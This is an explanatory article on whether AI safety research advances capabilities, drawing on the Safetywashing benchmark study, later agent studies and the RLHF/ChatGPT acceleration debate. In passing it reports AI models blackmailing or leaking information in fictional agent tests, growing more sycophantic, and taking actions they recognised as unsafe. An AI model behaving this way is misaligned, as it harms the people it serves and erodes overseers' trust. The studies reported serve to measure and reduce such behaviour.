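# Safety research that advances AI capabilities, and why leading developers and states may withhold safety knowledge

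## What counts as safety research, and how it can strengthen AI systems

AI safety research is technical work intended to reduce accidents and misuse involving artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An accident is unintended harm, such as when a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, and misuse is a user's deliberate attempt to cause harm, such as by asking the chatbot how to poison a neighbour. Safety researchers train AI models to refuse such requests, test what models can do before release, and study their internal computations to learn why they give particular answers. Some work at the companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others work at universities, often on government or charitable grants.

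Safety research can also make AI systems stronger. A model that follows instructions more reliably is both less likely to cause accidents and a better product. Competitors and people with bad intentions can copy the method if they read about it. A company or state that leads in AI may therefore hesitate to share what it knows about safety, even with a rival whose accidents could hurt people everywhere. How good a reason this is depends on what the particular safety work does, and for whom. People who argue about this often use the same few terms in different senses.

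### Basic terms

Engineers who try to stop a pharmacy's customer chatbot from inventing dosages are doing safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count any project aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI, including bias, loss of privacy and economic harm. They also count non-technical work, such as governance proposals. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety more narrowly, limiting it to settings without an adversary. That definition would still cover stopping the invented dosages, but presumably not refusing to help a customer who wants to poison someone.

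*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper for governments and foundations that fund safety work, defines a system as more capable if it does better at some set of tasks, or equally well on average over a wider set. By this definition, the pharmacy's chatbot becomes more capable when it learns to read Portuguese leaflets as well as it reads English ones.

Usefulness is what the developer and the users get out of a system, and it can rise while capability stays the same. If the chatbot gives the dose in its first paragraph instead of its sixth, it is no more capable, but customers will like it better. Guest and colleagues tie usefulness closely to alignment, which they define as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. Alignment is a large part of safety research, which also includes defence against attacks and monitoring for misuse.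 Developers nearly always intend their systems to be good at something, so alignment and capability are hard to separate. A forum post, *Alignment and capabilities*, gives the example of a chess program. Programmers want it to win, so a program that wins more often is both better aligned with their intention and more capable.

Differential progress means that safety advances faster than dangerous capability, as when a carmaker improves its brakes more than its engines. Greater capability can reduce some risks and increase others. A textbook page, *Safety and General Capabilities*, points out that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers and may also become better at deceiving people. A safety gain that comes with a large capability gain can therefore leave total risk unchanged or higher. Some people think the ratio of safety progress to capability progress matters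 less today than it will later, because researchers will then know what the risky systems look like and will have advanced AI to help them. Guest and colleagues reply that even on this view, the ratio will matter at some point.

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. If a pharmacy's chatbot takes five seconds longer to answer because it checks each dose against a reference table, the tax is those five seconds. The tax would be negative if the checks caught so many ordinary mistakes that customers preferred the slower version. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a post written partly for people who work on capability, uses the term for the view that safety and capability conflict, and counters that view with research that advances both. A negative tax makes adoption easier, since nobody has to force a company to use a method that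 improves its product, but it also makes the method worth copying for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Intention, method and effect

Harding and Kirk-Giannini sort research by its aim, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts the company's own projects in much the same way. It uses "capabilities" for work aimed at making systems better at any sort of task, "alignment capabilities" for new training methods meant to make models more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" for work on whether those methods succeed. Anthropic used this scheme to take a side in a long dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. RLHF earns money as well as making models safer. Anthropic holds that it was safety research, partly because later safety methods built on it.

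Classifying research by its aim has the advantage that researchers can state the aim before they start. But outsiders cannot see it, and insiders may have several. A forum writer called TW123 suspects that disputes over whether a lab is doing alignment or capability work are often really about whether someone is a good person for doing the research. That may matter a good deal to the researcher, but it doesn't help a regulator or a competitor predict what effects the finding will have once it is out.

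*Defining alignment research* (Richard Ngo, 2024) proposes sorting research by how people do it, using two axes. The first runs from improving a model's average performance to preventing its worst behaviour, which may be rare and may occur mainly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. The second runs from engineering, through the study of behaviour, to the study of what goes on inside the model. Ngo reserves the term "capabilities research" for work near the engineering and average-performance ends of the axes, such as making models bigger. He uses "alignment research" for work near the opposite ends, such as the theory of goal-directed agents. In his scheme, most machine learning research is neither, because it improves narrow applications.

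Ngo grants that where he places each field is subjective. A commenter under his post suggested a somewhat different test, based on whether a method works only where people can tolerate failures and fix them one by one, or also where a single failure is too many. Both tests still use method as a proxy. Ngo places mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained model, well towards the alignment side, but he also lists interpretability among the kinds of safety work that may draw more capable behaviour out of models.

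Safety research can also be defined by its effect on the system. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, advise researchers to measure performance on both the safety goal and ordinary tasks such as recognising images. If general performance rises too, they call this a "capabilities externality", meaning a capability spillover. They want researchers to show that the balance between safety and capability has improved, and suggest that more cautious researchers aim for almost no general gain. They think this is feasible, and give the example of anomaly detection (noticing when a model meets something unlike what it has seen before), where progress is possible without a substantial spillover. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, make measurement part of the definition of AI safety, which they describe as a set of research goals that can be separated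 empirically from general advances in capability.

Ngo's main objection is that nobody can sort research this way early enough, because great discoveries link fields in ways that become visible only as the work proceeds. He adds that safety researchers disagree about which effects are good, since they disagree about which dangers are likely. Inventors who test their own method face a further difficulty, because their tests cannot measure what a competitor makes of the idea two years later.

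RLHF can be classified by its aim, method or effect, and the three answers differ without contradicting one another. Anthropic counts it as safety research because of its purpose. In Ngo's table, it falls between the two corners, as engineering that deals with more than the average case. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite this type of work as a safety effort with predictable capability gains, because users prefer smarter models. The effect matters most when deciding whether to share a finding, but it is the hardest of the three to know beforehand. Funders have to choose before there are any effects, so they must rely on aim and method.

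### Three claims about who gains

Arguments for keeping safety work private tend to slide between three claims:

- Safety work raises the capability of everyone's systems.
- It helps a rival more than it helps the leader.
- Someone deliberately turns a safety result to harm.

A general gain, a larger gain for a rival, and harm each need different evidence. Comparing systems with and without the method is enough to show a general gain. Showing that a rival gains more requires knowing where both sides started and what each got. Harm requires someone with a harmful purpose, and it can occur without any change in capability.

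Suppose that two firms, Alder and Birch, sell software that looks for fractures in X-ray images. Alder's software finds 90 of every 100 fractures, and Birch's finds 80. Alder publishes a safety method that makes such software flag images when its results are uncertain, so that a doctor can check them. The method also helps the software find more fractures, and Alder's now finds 92 and Birch's 82. The safety work has improved both products equally, and nobody has a harmful use for it. Alder may still regret publishing, because keeping the method secret would have widened its lead from 10 fractures per 100 to 12.

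*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines cooperation between states such as the United States and China. It distinguishes the risk of advancing the global frontier of AI from the risk of advancing a rival relative to the leader. For example, shared software for running safety experiments might, with minor changes, also speed up capability research. But Bucknall and colleagues think it is less likely to give a rival a large, undetected advantage, because every partner has the same tools and can more easily notice how the others use them.

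Bucknall and colleagues add that joint work can expose secrets about other technologies, a risk that has little to do with AI capabilities. For instance, a study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure may require a detailed description of that infrastructure. They also list "opportunities for harm", by which they mean a partner planting a backdoor in a system it can access through the collaboration, or misusing resources such as shared computers. Repurposing a safety result is a broader worry, because anyone who can read a published paper can try it without a joint project or access to anybody's machines.

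### From alignment work to more capable systems

Guest and colleagues describe four routes by which alignment work might speed up the development of more capable AI:

- Alignment makes existing systems more useful. They then bring in more money for the next generation, and help engineers to build it.
- Alignment researchers come upon technical insights that also help in designing more capable models.
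- People who want to advance capability get hold of resources meant for alignment.
- Discussion of the dangers of AI increases interest in building powerful AI.

The three authors think these effects do damage only if they are large enough for dangerous capabilities to outpace safeguards, which include laws and institutions as well as technical methods. They expect well-chosen alignment work to do much more good than harm. They also doubt that technical insights are a major way alignment research advances capabilities, because many people are already trying to build more capable AI and what alignment researchers contribute by accident may add little.

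They express no such doubt about diverted resources. A researcher who wants to advance capability can apply to a public programme for alignment research and describe the project as risk reduction. Funders will find this hard to prevent because reasonable people disagree about whether a given piece of work mainly serves alignment or capability, and many pieces serve both. Both kinds of work also need much the same computing power and machine learning expertise, so the budget will not reveal the applicant's real aim.

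Guest and colleagues think the danger is greatest when programmes with a broad scope or a vague definition of safety give out large sums. They are somewhat concerned about vague proposals for a "Manhattan project" or a "CERN" for AI safety, but think a well-run version could be extremely beneficial. They propose making applicants explain in detail why a project would specifically reduce risk, and having outside experts look for flaws in the explanation.

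This account of how grant-making can go wrong is plausible, but it includes no documented case or estimate of the sums involved. Unlike in the other routes, the capability gain comes from work that only looked like safety research, so it is not, strictly speaking, a spillover from safety research. A leader who withheld genuine safety findings would therefore not prevent it, though better selection of grants might.

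Warnings about the dangers of AI can advance its capabilities by increasing interest in it. Arguments that AI could be very dangerous usually include the claim that it could be very powerful. Some people who hear this will remember mainly that AI could be powerful, and hurry to build such systems for fear that others will get there first. Guest and colleagues give the examples of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, whose founders all acted, to varying degrees, out of concern about large-scale risks from AI. All three organisations went on to lead the advance of AI capabilities.

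Anthropic's own explanation shows how concern about AI can lead people to build it. Its founders wrote in 2023 that the impact of AI might compare with that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that they were not confident it would go well. They wanted to do safety research by experiment, and argued that this requires the largest models, because many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. A safety-minded organisation therefore had to be able to work with such models itself. The company acknowledged that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but did not offer it to the public until the gap between Claude and the best public systems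 was smaller.

In a forum thread, *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a commenter complained that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two supposedly safety-minded companies, were noticeably accelerating AI progress by racing each other. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already rejected the more general argument that a team with the purest motives must race ahead of everyone else. They called it highly dubious that anyone could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field, and thought that the same resources might reduce risk more if they went directly into safety research. They also denied that safety researchers need to advance capabilities to study long-term problems, because plenty of neglected problems can already be studied and the rest of the field will supply more capable models anyway. Much of the disagreement is about whether the most important problems appear in models that others have already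 built.

Guest and colleagues think further warnings may have little effect, because the potential power of AI already gets so much public attention. That is a reasonable view of one more report or speech in 2023, but it doesn't show how much effect the early warnings had, when fewer people took powerful AI seriously and a handful of founders could change the field. The founding of AI companies doesn't show this either, since other companies might have built similar systems a little later.

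Withholding technical findings would not close this route either, because the claim that AI will be powerful draws people in, and anyone who publicly warns of large-scale danger has to make some version of that claim. Guest and colleagues suggest changing the setting in which people hear it. Developers could commit to sharing the benefits of powerful AI, which would give others less reason to rush. It may also help, in some contexts, to talk less about military uses, since people often treat national security as zero-sum and then argue about who will build the risky systems rather than whether anyone will make them safe.

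## How closely safety scores track general capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to report a safety gain together with any capability spillover. In their hypothetical example, model B scores higher than model A on a safety test but no higher on ordinary tasks, while model C scores higher than A on both. B is clearly an improvement in safety, but C may not be, because greater capability reduces some risks and increases others. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to improve the "safety-capabilities ratio", which in practice means making models safer than ordinary progress would have made them.

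Ordinary progress makes models safer in some respects. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before developers adapt it to particular tasks, makes models more accurate and better at handling unusual inputs. Hendrycks and Mazeika found that more accurate image classifiers tended to be better at detecting anomalies. Some methods made classifiers better at detection than their accuracy alone would predict.

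Hendrycks and Mazeika find it hard to separate two safety goals, truthfulness and satisfying user preferences, from capability. They break truthfulness down into accuracy, honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right). Improving accuracy, for example by teaching a chatbot the correct boiling point of ethanol, is capability work, so they advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty. Users also prefer smarter models, so training a model on their preferences partly trains it to be smarter. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather see researchers model lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. This is difficult because nobody can score friendship as quickly as a user can compare two summaries.

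The following illustration uses invented numbers. A new training method adds 8 points to a model's safety score and 10 points to its capability score. If models normally gain 0.7 safety points for each point of capability, then 10 points of capability would have brought 7 safety points anyway:

distinct safety gain = 8 − (0.7 × 10) = 1

Only 1 of the 8 points is a distinct safety gain. The other 7 are still worth having, but any method that added 10 points of capability would probably have brought them too. The distinct gain depends heavily on the normal rate. It disappears at 0.8 safety points per capability point and doubles at 0.6. Subtraction also works better here than a ratio, because a method that adds 3 safety points and no capability has a distinct gain of 3 but no finite ratio.

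### The "Safetywashing" study

This sum requires knowing how safety scores normally move with capability. Ren, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues studied this in 2024 across dozens of language models. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues began by collecting the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests. The models ranged from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to Falcon, with 180 billion. The tests included school mathematics, medical exam questions, common sense and logical reasoning. The researchers rescaled each test's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely scattered scores would not dominate the rest.

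They then reduced the 12 scores to one by principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most:

capability score of a model = w₁ × (score on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on test 12)

The method chooses weights w whose squares add up to 1. The resulting single score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which developers had not yet trained to hold conversations. Among the chat models, scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

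Finally, Ren and colleagues gave the same models a range of safety tests, reversed scores where necessary so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capability score, which compares rankings. It is 1 if the models rank in the same order on safety and capability, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It does not measure how much the safety score changes with each capability point, which the calculation above requires.

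They count any correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. Their capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
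| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as graded by another model | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
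| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding prejudiced guesses when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

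Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks (standard tests) they examined largely track capability. Models do well on most of the tests at the top of the table by knowing and understanding more. Researchers use QuALITY and GPQA to study "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Ren and colleagues also say that many methods from this field tend to be repackaged ways of raising general capability. Their correlations make that suspicion reasonable, but they did not test the methods themselves.

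The results for ethics suggest a difference between knowing what is right and doing it. More capable models recognised moral considerations better, but were more sycophantic and behaved worse in the adventure games. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction tentatively and warn against relying on it for a new benchmark without measuring that benchmark's correlation with general capability. Robustness tests also split, with a correlation of about 0.8 on ANLI, a set of language puzzles that people wrote to fool earlier models, and a negative one on the jailbreak tests.

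How closely a safety property appears to track capability can depend on how it is scored. Ren and colleagues found that calibration had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy when they measured it by the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but 0.96 when they used the Brier score, another common measure. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term, p(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. To take invented numbers again, suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Lower Brier scores are better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated when it isn't. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare calibration methods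 on a single model.

WMDP scores have a correlation of −0.88 with general capability, so ranking models from most to least capable nearly ranks them from worst to best WMDP score. Ren and colleagues say the tests are not prone to safetywashing, because a developer who simply trains a bigger model will see its score get worse. This does stop developers from publicizing greater capability as greater safety, but the scores still largely reflect capability. The tests become informative when a developer tries to remove the hazardous knowledge from a model and keep the rest, which is one of the uses their designers had in mind.

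Safetywashing can be unintentional. Ren and colleagues think that work often counts as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. They also blame companies' public relations and researchers' wish to please grant-makers. In their example from industry, Google DeepMind reported results from an easier part of BBQ as a safety metric for its Gemma models. The text in that part contains the answer, and BBQ's designers had included that part only as a comparison. Scores on it had a 0.77 correlation with capability.

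### From correlation to spillover

None of these correlations shows that safety research made a model more capable. Spending more computing power on training can raise both scores at once. Ren and colleagues estimated the training computation of 21 of their 26 chat models and found that it had a correlation of 0.80 with MT-Bench scores, almost the same as capability had. A company could therefore raise its MT-Bench score without doing any safety research. This supports the charge that some safety scores are easy to inflate, but the spillover that might lead a leading developer or state to withhold safety research goes in the opposite direction, from safety work to capability.

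Evidence of spillover requires comparing the same model with and without the safety method. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant is one way to control for capability, but they doubt it will last as a norm, because developers have strong reasons to raise their scores by any means that works once a benchmark becomes popular. This is a good objection to public league tables, but it matters less to a company deciding whether to publish one method, since the company can run the comparison privately.

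The range of models tested also affects the result. When models run from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, some are worse than others at nearly everything, which tends to produce high correlations. The link could be much weaker among a few leading models of similar capability, which are the models a leader and its closest rival would have.

A property can also matter a great deal even if it closely follows capability. A hospital needs its chatbot to give correct doses whether or not bigger models make fewer mistakes. Ren and colleagues don't deny this. They argue that if a property improves as models grow, the rest of the field will probably improve it anyway, so safety researchers might do more good on problems that persist or get worse. This is sensible advice, but ranking properties by their correlation with capability doesn't show when any of them will be good enough. Suppose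 three successive models give a wrong dose once in 50, once in 100 and once in 200 answers. The hospital still couldn't use any of them unsupervised, even though safety correlates perfectly with capability.

A low correlation does not show that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near 0 and measure nothing. A safety score that rises with every larger model could also give companies a false sense of security. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the worry that safety work has this effect and leads companies to release models earlier. In 2022 they thought many companies did too little safety work for this to be the main problem, but they wanted the field to guard against it later.

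### Newer models and AI agents

All the models in the 2024 study now belong to earlier generations. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models from Llama 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash. They collected results on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight, four because the best models barely outscored average ones and four because scores depended too much on how a model formatted its answer. They grouped the benchmarks by what their designers meant to measure and checked whether those in the same group ranked models similarly, rather than calculating a single capability score.

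Tests of reasoning and knowledge mostly correlated with one another, both within each group and across the two. Safety tests were often less consistent as a group. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind, though the correlations with capability were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers, and found that treating ethics and capability tests as measures of one underlying ability predicted models' answers nearly as well as treating them separately. The overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so the link between safety and capability scores was not limited to the generation of models that Ren and colleagues examined.

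The two studies partly disagree on bias. Ren and colleagues found low correlations for most of their bias tests, including the ambiguous questions in BBQ. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Differences in scoring or in the choice of models could explain the disagreement. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. In another test, a model predicts from someone's age, education, race and sex whether they earn more than $50,000. A model that has more information about real inequality may treat the groups more differently and so score as less fair.

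Some of the correlation between benchmarks comes from the format of the test. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. A safety test and a capability test may therefore rank models similarly partly because both are multiple choice. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement among safety tests need not mean that the tests are bad, since safety may have many parts that do not rise and fall together.

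In AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools instead of only answering questions, greater capability can accompany both better task performance and more harmful behaviour. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using two knowledge tests to measure capability. More capable models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding such behaviour). Extending the second comparison to 40 models weakened the correlation to −0.16, though the estimates were too uncertain to show whether it had really changed.

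Wang and colleagues describe all their analyses as exploratory, and their early results show how unreliable small samples are. Across seven models, two of their safety measures had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a strong conflict, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. They also found that AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, counts failed attempts as safe. An agent that attempts fraud but lacks the skill to complete it can therefore score as well as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weaker models on science questions, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18.

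The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several other benchmarks on which agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. It also cites preliminary evidence that more capable models can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. This fits the gap between moral knowledge and behaviour in the 2024 results.

The correlation between jailbreak resistance and general capability may have moved the other way, from negative to positive. Ren and colleagues found that resistance fell somewhat as capability rose, whereas Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation among 21 models and a positive correlation of 0.34 among 41. The two studies used different tests and models, so their results don't prove a trend. Such a shift would make sense, though, if the developers of the strongest models had since put more work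 into resisting jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues had advised repeating the measurements as training methods change.

Wang and colleagues also compared seven developers. After adjusting for capability, they found that differences between companies accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. Each company contributed only a few models, and the two knowledge tests may have missed some of what makes an agent capable. But the result suggests that some developers do something that makes their models safer without raising general capability. If so, a rival could copy it and gain little besides safety, although the comparison does not show what these developers do differently.

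## Human-feedback training and other safety methods that made AI more useful

RLHF began as safety research and became part of a very popular product, so it is a good case for studying capability spillover. Correlations between benchmarks cannot show spillover, but in 2022 OpenAI published a more direct test, which compared models trained with RLHF to the same kind of model without it. The RLHF models were much more useful, though it is much less clear how far RLHF hastened dangerous AI.

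### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, gets a numerical reward, and gradually does more of whatever earns a high reward. This works well when engineers can write a formula for the reward, as with points in a video game. Writing one for a task like cleaning a table is harder. If an engineer rewards a robot whenever its camera detects no crumbs, the robot can earn the same reward by throwing a cloth over the crumbs.

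Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, linked this problem to the concern that AI systems might pursue goals other than the ones people want. They let people judge behaviour instead of defining it. Their method has three parts:

- Contractors watch two clips of the system attempting a task, each a second or two long, and choose the better one.
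- A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the contractors' choices.
- The system trains further, with the reward model supplying the rewards.

The reward model scores every moment of a clip, adds up the scores, and converts the totals for clips A and B into a probability:

probability that a person prefers A = e^(total A) / (e^(total A) + e^(total B))

If A's total is 2 and B's is 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If people choose A only half the time, training moves the two totals closer together. Christiano and colleagues ran all three parts at once, so people kept judging the system's latest behaviour. This stopped the system from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

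The contractors judged less than 1% of what the system did. With about an hour of their time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no obvious hand-written reward. Christiano and colleagues expected benefits beyond safety. Because many tasks have goals that are hard to specify, they thought overcoming this difficulty could let people use machine learning far more widely.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

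In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano explains that he saw RLHF as a first step. He expected it to run into trouble once people could no longer judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and had more elaborate methods in mind for that stage. Those methods also needed human judgements, which most researchers he knew before 2017 thought would be too expensive. A trial with a language model in mid-2017 did not look worth expanding. OpenAI finished its first language-model project of this kind in 2019, and a later team refined the method until it seemed good enough for products.

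*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied human-feedback training to GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user asks. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt. A reward model learned from these rankings, and the language model was trained to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

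People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often in tasks such as summarizing (21% against 41%). The final training of the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was better value than training larger models. This gave companies a commercial reason to do alignment work.

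Whether InstructGPT was also more capable than GPT-3 depends on the task. It followed instructions better, including those in languages other than English and those about computer code, though both made up a tiny part of its training data. GPT-3 could do many of the same things, but users had to write careful prompts, so much of the gain was in usefulness. RLHF made the model worse on several tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some next-word prediction back into the training.

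InstructGPT was also easier to misuse. It usually followed harmful instructions, and when prompted to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a model that follows its user's intentions more closely can write more convincing misinformation.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. In February 2023, Reuters reported an analyst's finding that ChatGPT had the fastest-growing user base on record. A critic of Christiano said ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and guessed that it had added roughly $10 billion to investment in AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

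### Did RLHF bring dangerous AI closer?

The case against RLHF research needs four premises:

- RLHF made language models much more useful than the available alternatives would have.
- This usefulness brought more money and people into AI development.
- Without safety researchers, the same gain would have come considerably later.
- The acceleration did more harm than the research did good.

Christiano doubts that RLHF was much better than the alternatives. He thinks OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT to imitate good conversations and had about as much success. The InstructGPT results are some evidence against this, because people preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model trained only to imitate contractors' examples. But the results don't show how much better the preferred answers were, or whether customers would have paid for the difference.

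OpenAI later trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model. A commenter who used OpenAI's models most days found that the big improvement had come with 002. Another had tested 002 in conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better. The models may have differed in other ways, so neither impression isolates the effect of RLHF. The imitation method also used human ratings, so it is not a fully independent substitute for RLHF.

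The critic's best example was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Sydney behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable, and he believed, based on someone else's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter blamed poor training, since Sydney repeated itself more than some older models that also lacked RLHF. A third suggested that RLHF adds little to a model's good answers but does more to prevent bad ones. If so, safety made the product saleable, because a company would struggle to sell a chatbot that insults its customers.

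The two sides disagreed less about investment than their opening statements suggested. Christiano thought ChatGPT caused a stir mainly because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become, which he thought they would have noticed anyway by the time OpenAI released GPT-4. But when the critic said he meant $10 billion out of a total of $200–500 billion a year, Christiano was probably happy to agree. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the $10 billion would go more directly into general AI and might intensify racing between companies. All of these figures are guesses, as is Christiano's much smaller figure of a few days for his own work on RLHF and early language models.

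Much of the remaining disagreement is about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialized in reinforcement learning and would have tried RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT the only capability-focused lab to set up RLHF was Anthropic, which shared many of its people with OpenAI's earlier effort.

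*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) adds that markets overlook things when few informed people are competing. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked on the most advanced models, and they faced little commercial pressure. For example, a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about asking a model to reason in steps a few years before the technique became widely known. This is decent evidence that even a useful idea that is easy to apply can go unused for some time.

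Like Guest and colleagues, Christiano expects safety researchers to contribute little to capabilities by accident. He adds that they are a small minority, and that adding people to a crowded field brings diminishing returns. This is a sensible starting assumption for an average project, but it applies less well to RLHF, which people chose to discuss because it was unusually successful. Christiano accepts that the details of a particular case can outweigh the assumption.

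Even a real acceleration might not be harmful on balance. Christiano worries about an "overhang", in which people underestimate existing AI systems, realize this late, and then advance abruptly. He would rather have slower change later, when researchers can study systems that are closer to being dangerous. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that nobody can bring out a model's unused abilities without in effect discovering new ones, and that no theory can predict which of them are safe.

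Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would give people, whether or not the system escapes their control. On this view, a method that makes AI more obedient does little to remove the danger and may bring it closer.

Christiano concedes that if RLHF arrived early, the safety benefit was smaller than he had expected. He had hoped that having it early would let researchers start on the more advanced methods, but most of that follow-up work did not go well with models of GPT-3's size. He had underestimated the necessary model size by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could perhaps have worked on something else while others developed RLHF.

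### How much sooner?

An invented example shows how the assumptions fit together. Suppose that safety researchers develop a method 12 months before anyone else would have, and that 20% of the field's later progress depends on it. Without the method, the field would spend those 12 months moving at 80% of its actual speed, and would make only 9.6 months' worth of progress. It would then get the method and return to full speed, but remain 2.4 months behind:

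net acceleration = 12 months × 0.20 = 2.4 months

| Changed assumption | Calculation | Net acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 × 0.20 | 2.4 months |
| Others would have had the method 3 months later | 3 × 0.20 | 0.6 months |
| Others would have had it 24 months later | 24 × 0.20 | 4.8 months |
| Only 5% of progress depends on it | 12 × 0.05 | 0.6 months |
| 40% of progress depends on it | 12 × 0.40 | 4.8 months |
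| A substitute would have brought three quarters of the benefit | 12 × 0.20 × 0.25 | 0.6 months |
| The field would later have made up half the lost ground | 12 × 0.20 × 0.5 | 1.2 months |
| New investment also speeds up the whole field by 2% for five years | 2.4 + (60 × 0.02) | 3.6 months |

The basic estimate of 2.4 months, or about 10 weeks, happens to fall within the critic's range for ChatGPT. With a good substitute, it drops to less than 3 weeks, which is within Christiano's range. So two people who disagreed only about the quality of the substitutes could end up as far apart as Christiano and the critic.

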